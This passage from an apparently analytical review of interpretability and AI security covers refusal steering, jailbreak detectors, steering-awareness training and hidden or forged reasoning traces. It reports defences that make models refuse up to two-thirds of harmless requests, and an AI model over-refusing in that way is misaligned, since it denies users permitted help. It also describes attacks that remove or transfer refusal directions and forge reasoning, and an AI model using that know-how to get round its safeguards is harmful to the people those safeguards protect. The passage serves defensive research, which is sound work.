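Training the 30B model to follow instructions made it about 23 points better at obeying the safe instruction and 22 points better at obeying the unsafe one, as the argument predicts. The 4B model improved by 19 points on the safe instruction but only 6 on the unsafe one. These comparisons are rough, because the models sometimes produced nonsense before this training and Hoscilowicz left those answers out.

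A more serious limitation of the experiment as a security test is that the two instructions never competed. Each appeared alone, at the end of the prompt. A model could follow either one perfectly in that setting and still follow its owner's instruction over an attacker's when the owner's is in the system prompt and the attacker's is in a web page. Testing that conflict would measure how much more control the owner has than the attacker, which is what a provider needs to know. The experiment also had no run without an added instruction, so the figures don't show how far each instruction moved the model from its usual behaviour.

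Hoscilowicz tested only prompts and left activation steering to later work. But the argument probably extends to labelled features, since a feature has the same effect regardless of who amplifies it. If so, it also applies to unlabelled features and to every hidden layer of an open model. The owner and the attacker have equal power over the model because they have equal access to it. Hoscilowicz reaches a similar practical conclusion, writing that keeping the weights private is the only widely deployed way to give the owner more control than the attacker.

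### What defenders lose without labels

The opposing argument is that attackers can do well while ignoring meaning, as with averaged random vectors, Kazemi's refusal neuron and Parekh's backdoor in wordless models. Removing the labels would not stop any of these attacks, but it would make it harder for the people responsible for a system to see what it is doing.

The loss is clearest for reasoning traces. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the trace showed the inserted hint, but the models' explanations usually didn't.

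The argument is weaker for automatic detectors, which need examples of what to detect and access to the activations, but don't need names for what they find. For example, the role probe that caught forged user messages learned from conversations filled with random words. So defenders can often manage without named concepts too.

People need labels most when they don't know what they are looking for. An attacker has a goal and can keep any change that achieves it, even one that makes no sense. An auditor looking for unexpected behaviour can't write a detector for a problem nobody has thought of, but might notice it while reading a trace. This seems the best reason to keep systems readable, although the benefit is hard to measure because in most experiments researchers specify in advance what the detector should count as an attack.

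### Turning up refusal all the time

Defenders have tried steering models along the same directions that attackers use, but toward refusal. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) did this with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the output of the model's sixth layer. To find features behind refusal, they recorded which were active while the model refused a single harmful request. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They turned up these candidates and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals.

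This defence uses a readable feature without relying on its label. O'Brien and colleagues avoided automatically generated labels because a description of when a feature is active does not always predict the effect of amplifying it.

They held the chosen feature at a constant value of 10 or 12 throughout every conversation. The table compares this with a system prompt instruction to consider safety. The first two rows come from WildGuard, a public test set, and the third from an attack that works towards a harmful request over several messages.

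| Measure | No defence | Safety prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success of the gradual attack | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School maths | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At a setting of 12, the feature stopped nearly all the harmful requests in the first row, but the model also refused two-thirds of harmless ones and its maths score fell by more than half. The safety prompt worked better than either setting against the gradual attack, and it barely lowered the maths and general knowledge scores.

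The test scores may have fallen because the feature carries information that the model needs for other work, or because any push that large does similar damage. Holding an unrelated feature at an equally disruptive value would help to separate these explanations. Over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores, because the model never refused a test question. The SAE's imperfect copy of the activations doesn't explain them either, because the researchers added back what the copy missed.

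### Steering only when a detector fires

A defence can avoid some of this damage by leaving most prompts alone. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) looks for two signals in a prompt, one for harmful content and one for wording that persuades a model to comply. To find the first, the method pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtracts the activations in each pair, and takes the direction $v$ that accounts for most of the differences. To find the second, it does the same with jailbreaks and plain harmful requests.

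They also make each direction readable by scoring every token in the model's vocabulary:

$$\text{scores} = W_{\text{out}}^{\top} v$$

where $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into words. The persuasion direction scores highly on words such as "sure", and the harm direction on words such as "danger". This helps a researcher check that the directions make sense, but the detector itself compares activations and would work equally well without the words.

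If both signals are present, JBShield strengthens the harm signal and weakens the persuasion signal. Across five open models and nine kinds of jailbreak, this cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%, and setup required only 30 example jailbreaks. An attacker with the weights could make the opposite edits to the same two signals.

Zhang and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 95%, which may still mean many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose the detector misjudges 5% of jailbreaks and 5% of normal prompts, and that one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak. For every 1,000 prompts, it would probably catch the one jailbreak but also flag about 50 normal prompts, pushing the model to treat each of them as dangerous.

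Bosco and Srinivasan's gate uses a simpler rule. A linear classifier reads the activations once per prompt and estimates the probability $p$ that the request is harmful. If $p$ is above a threshold $\theta$, the software adds the refusal direction throughout the reply:

$$y \rightarrow y + \alpha u \quad \text{if } p > \theta$$

Here $y$ is the output that a layer is about to add to the residual stream, and $u$ is the refusal direction computed from those outputs. Most of the tests used Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at earlier words. For jailbreaks that dictate the opening of the reply, the gate reduced the success rate from 98% to 5%. The rate fell less for jailbreaks that give the model a character to play, from 81.5% to 30%.

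Without the detector, the same steering stopped just as many attacks but made the model refuse 86% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. With the detector, the model refused 12%, the same as with no defence. This comparison makes the detector look better than it is, because the harmless requests resembled those used to train it. On a harder set of harmless requests, the model refused 46.3%. The detector wrongly fired on 21% of this set, so the model refused at least 25% of the set without being steered.

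Bosco and Srinivasan then tried returning a fixed refusal message, instead of steering, whenever the same detector fired. This worked as well as the gate and refused 47.5% of the harder set, so steering added no protection, as they state. A provider could use the detector without changing the activations.

When an attacker tuned prompts against the defence on Falcon-Mamba, the detector fired on all 100 prompts, and the attack success rate was 1%, compared with 15% without the gate. The same kind of attack weakened the detector on a conventional model. In both cases the attacker could change only the prompt, so the results don't apply to an attacker who has the weights and can switch the detector off.

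Bosco and Srinivasan's more lasting result is that different kinds of model represent refusal in much the same way. They rotated a harm direction from Llama into Falcon-Mamba and used it there to detect harmful prompts. When they had few labelled examples for Falcon-Mamba, the transferred direction detected 74.2% of harmful prompts in unfamiliar categories, compared with 62.8% for a direction computed from those examples, with false alarms held at 5%. But attackers can transfer directions too. Removing a direction transferred from Falcon-Mamba made Llama give harmful answers to 79% of requests, compared with 50.5% for removing Llama's own direction.

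### Models that notice steering

A different approach is to teach the model to recognise that somebody is steering it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models on 500 concepts. In half the examples, they added a concept's steering vector and taught the model to report the concept. The other examples contained no vector, a random vector, or a prompt that suggested the wrong concept.

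Before training, the seven models rarely detected steering. After training, the best one, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of steering vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training and named the concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven gave a false alarm on prompts without steering.

They had learned to detect only a fairly narrow range of vectors. Gemma 2 9B detected at least 64% of vectors when their overlap with the usual kind of steering vector was about 0.7 or more, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. It detected fewer than 10% of vectors from methods with an overlap below 0.3. It also ignored nearly all random vectors, as it had been trained to. Yet random vectors can break refusals, so an attacker could use them without being detected. A poisoned Spanish vector might also get through if the model detected it but reported only "Spanish".

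Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it. In a test on factual questions, the researchers steered five models towards particular wrong answers. All five gave those answers more often after the detection training, and Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase may come from the trained models staying fluent under strong steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B model's replies were incoherent, so they couldn't count as the chosen wrong answer.

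A worse side effect of the training was that Qwen 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23% without any steering. When the researchers steered towards compliance, the trained model complied 32–36 percentage points more often than the original at every steering strength. About 22 of those points match the difference without steering, so perhaps 10–14 reflect greater sensitivity to the steering vector.

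Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute the rise in compliance to fine-tuning in general, which can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. That is plausible, but to confirm it they would need to give the model the same amount of training without steering vectors. If compliance again rose to 23%, learning to detect steering would not be the cause. Adding refusals to the training examples might then be enough to prevent the increase.

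The models also lost other abilities. Gemma's score on school maths fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the trained changes at 90% of their full size raised the score to 33.2% and kept the detection, but that is still too large a loss for a method that only detects steering and doesn't stop it. An operator who hosts the model can detect steering more easily by having the software that adds the vector keep a log.

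### Does showing the reasoning weaken security?

None of the seven cases includes a test of whether letting auditors read a model's reasoning makes the model easier to attack. Such a test would take two copies of one model with the same training, one with its reasoning trace visible and one with it hidden, and attackers with equal time and access.

The closest evidence is about how much a model uses its reasoning, not who can see it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares models on how much their answers depend on the steps they write and how readily those answers change to match a user's opinion. Models that relied more on their steps tended to change their answers more readily, and few models both relied on their steps and kept their answers when a user disagreed.

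This supports a cautious version of the worry, because a trace is informative when the model relies on it, and an attacker could then influence the model by changing the trace. But the models differ in many ways besides their use of reasoning. Those trained by reinforcement learning to reason tended to rely on their steps more, and the same training might separately have made them agreeable. Giving in to a user's opinion is also different from obeying a forged trace. Most importantly, hiding the reasoning from auditors wouldn't change how much the model relies on it.

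Hiding a model's reasoning gives attackers fewer samples to copy, but the protection is limited because forgeries copied from o1 also worked on o3-mini. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) studies users who try to extract hidden reasoning using only prompts that contain worked examples from other questions. The paper checks the results on open models, where the real trace is available, to see whether the extracted reasoning reflects the model's own or is a plausible invention. The difference matters to a competitor who wants to train on the reasoning, but a forger might be satisfied with a plausible invention.

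Showing everyone the trace has another drawback, because the trace can contain harmful details that the answer leaves out. *Chain of Risk* argues for judging the trace and the answer separately for this reason, and scores both against 20 safety principles in 15 reasoning models. A provider can avoid this problem, and most of the help that public traces give forgers, by showing the raw trace only to auditors under controlled access.

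### Five designs compared

Hiding the trace is one of five broad ways to protect a readable step. They leave an auditor with very different amounts to read.

| Design | What it helps to stop | What can still get through | What an auditor can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the step | Copying the model's style; harmful details reaching users | Forgeries in a borrowed style | The provider's own staff can read everything, outsiders usually a summary |
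| Authenticate it | Altered blocks, and misplaced ones if the check covers where they belong | Bad reasoning that the model wrote itself | Everything, if the provider grants access |
| Restrict who can write to it | Direct edits by customers | Prompts and hostile web pages | Everything, if the provider grants access |
| Train the model to resist edits | Most hostile openings in the trace | Retraining by someone with the weights | The full trace, though the answer may not follow from it |
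| Make the concept hard to locate | Removal of one direction | Fine-tuning | With decoys, a false direction unless the developer shares the true one; with INSEP, a weaker signal |

Hiding the reasoning is the worst of these options for outside auditors. Panfilov and colleagues found that some summaries misdescribe the reasoning, which they could discover only by decoding the full traces. The August fixes blocked that method for both attackers and researchers, so an outsider who wants to check a summary now needs the provider's cooperation.

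Authentication doesn't require secrecy. The providers' likely method already protects a readable label alongside the encrypted text, so it could protect a readable trace in the same way. Customers could then read the reasoning, and any block changed before it was returned to the provider would fail the check. The provider would lose its protection against distillation, and forgers would gain samples of the model's style. A company that cared more about inspection than copying could still use this method to make the stored trace readable and hard to alter. It wouldn't stop forged reasoning in a web page, because that text arrives as ordinary input.

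Restricting write access interferes least with reading. An auditor can get a copy of the trace or the feature readings without being able to change them, and the restriction doesn't require making the model worse at anything. Goodfire's experience with "brand identity" shows that a provider has to restrict more than the features with alarming names. A provider can avoid that problem by not offering steering to customers, but then it can't sell steering as a product.

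Training a model to resist edits to its reasoning trace leaves the trace visible but can make it less informative, as in RECAP's whole-trace test. Auditors could still learn something from the trace if they knew which part the model wrote, so providers should record where any inserted text begins and ends.

These designs mostly protect models on a company's own servers. Once the weights are public, anyone can skip the authentication, change the permissions and retrain the model. Hoscilowicz discusses several ways to give people a model they can run but can't easily modify. One is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so a user could run the model without seeing its weights. It is still far too slow for large language models and would also prevent an outside auditor from reading the activations.

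Another option is to release a "fragile" model, whose other abilities collapse when somebody tries to fine-tune it. Its activations would remain readable, but Hoscilowicz considers current methods a deterrent at best. They would also hinder honest users who want to adapt the model.

A developer could instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge before release, so that stripping the refusals wouldn't unlock it. Readability would then add little to that particular risk, since finding the refusal direction would give an attacker nothing useful. But a model that fails to answer may still contain the knowledge, and the Fool's Gold defence is designed to hide knowledge in this way. To check, an auditor would have to fine-tune a copy on related material and see how quickly the knowledge returned.
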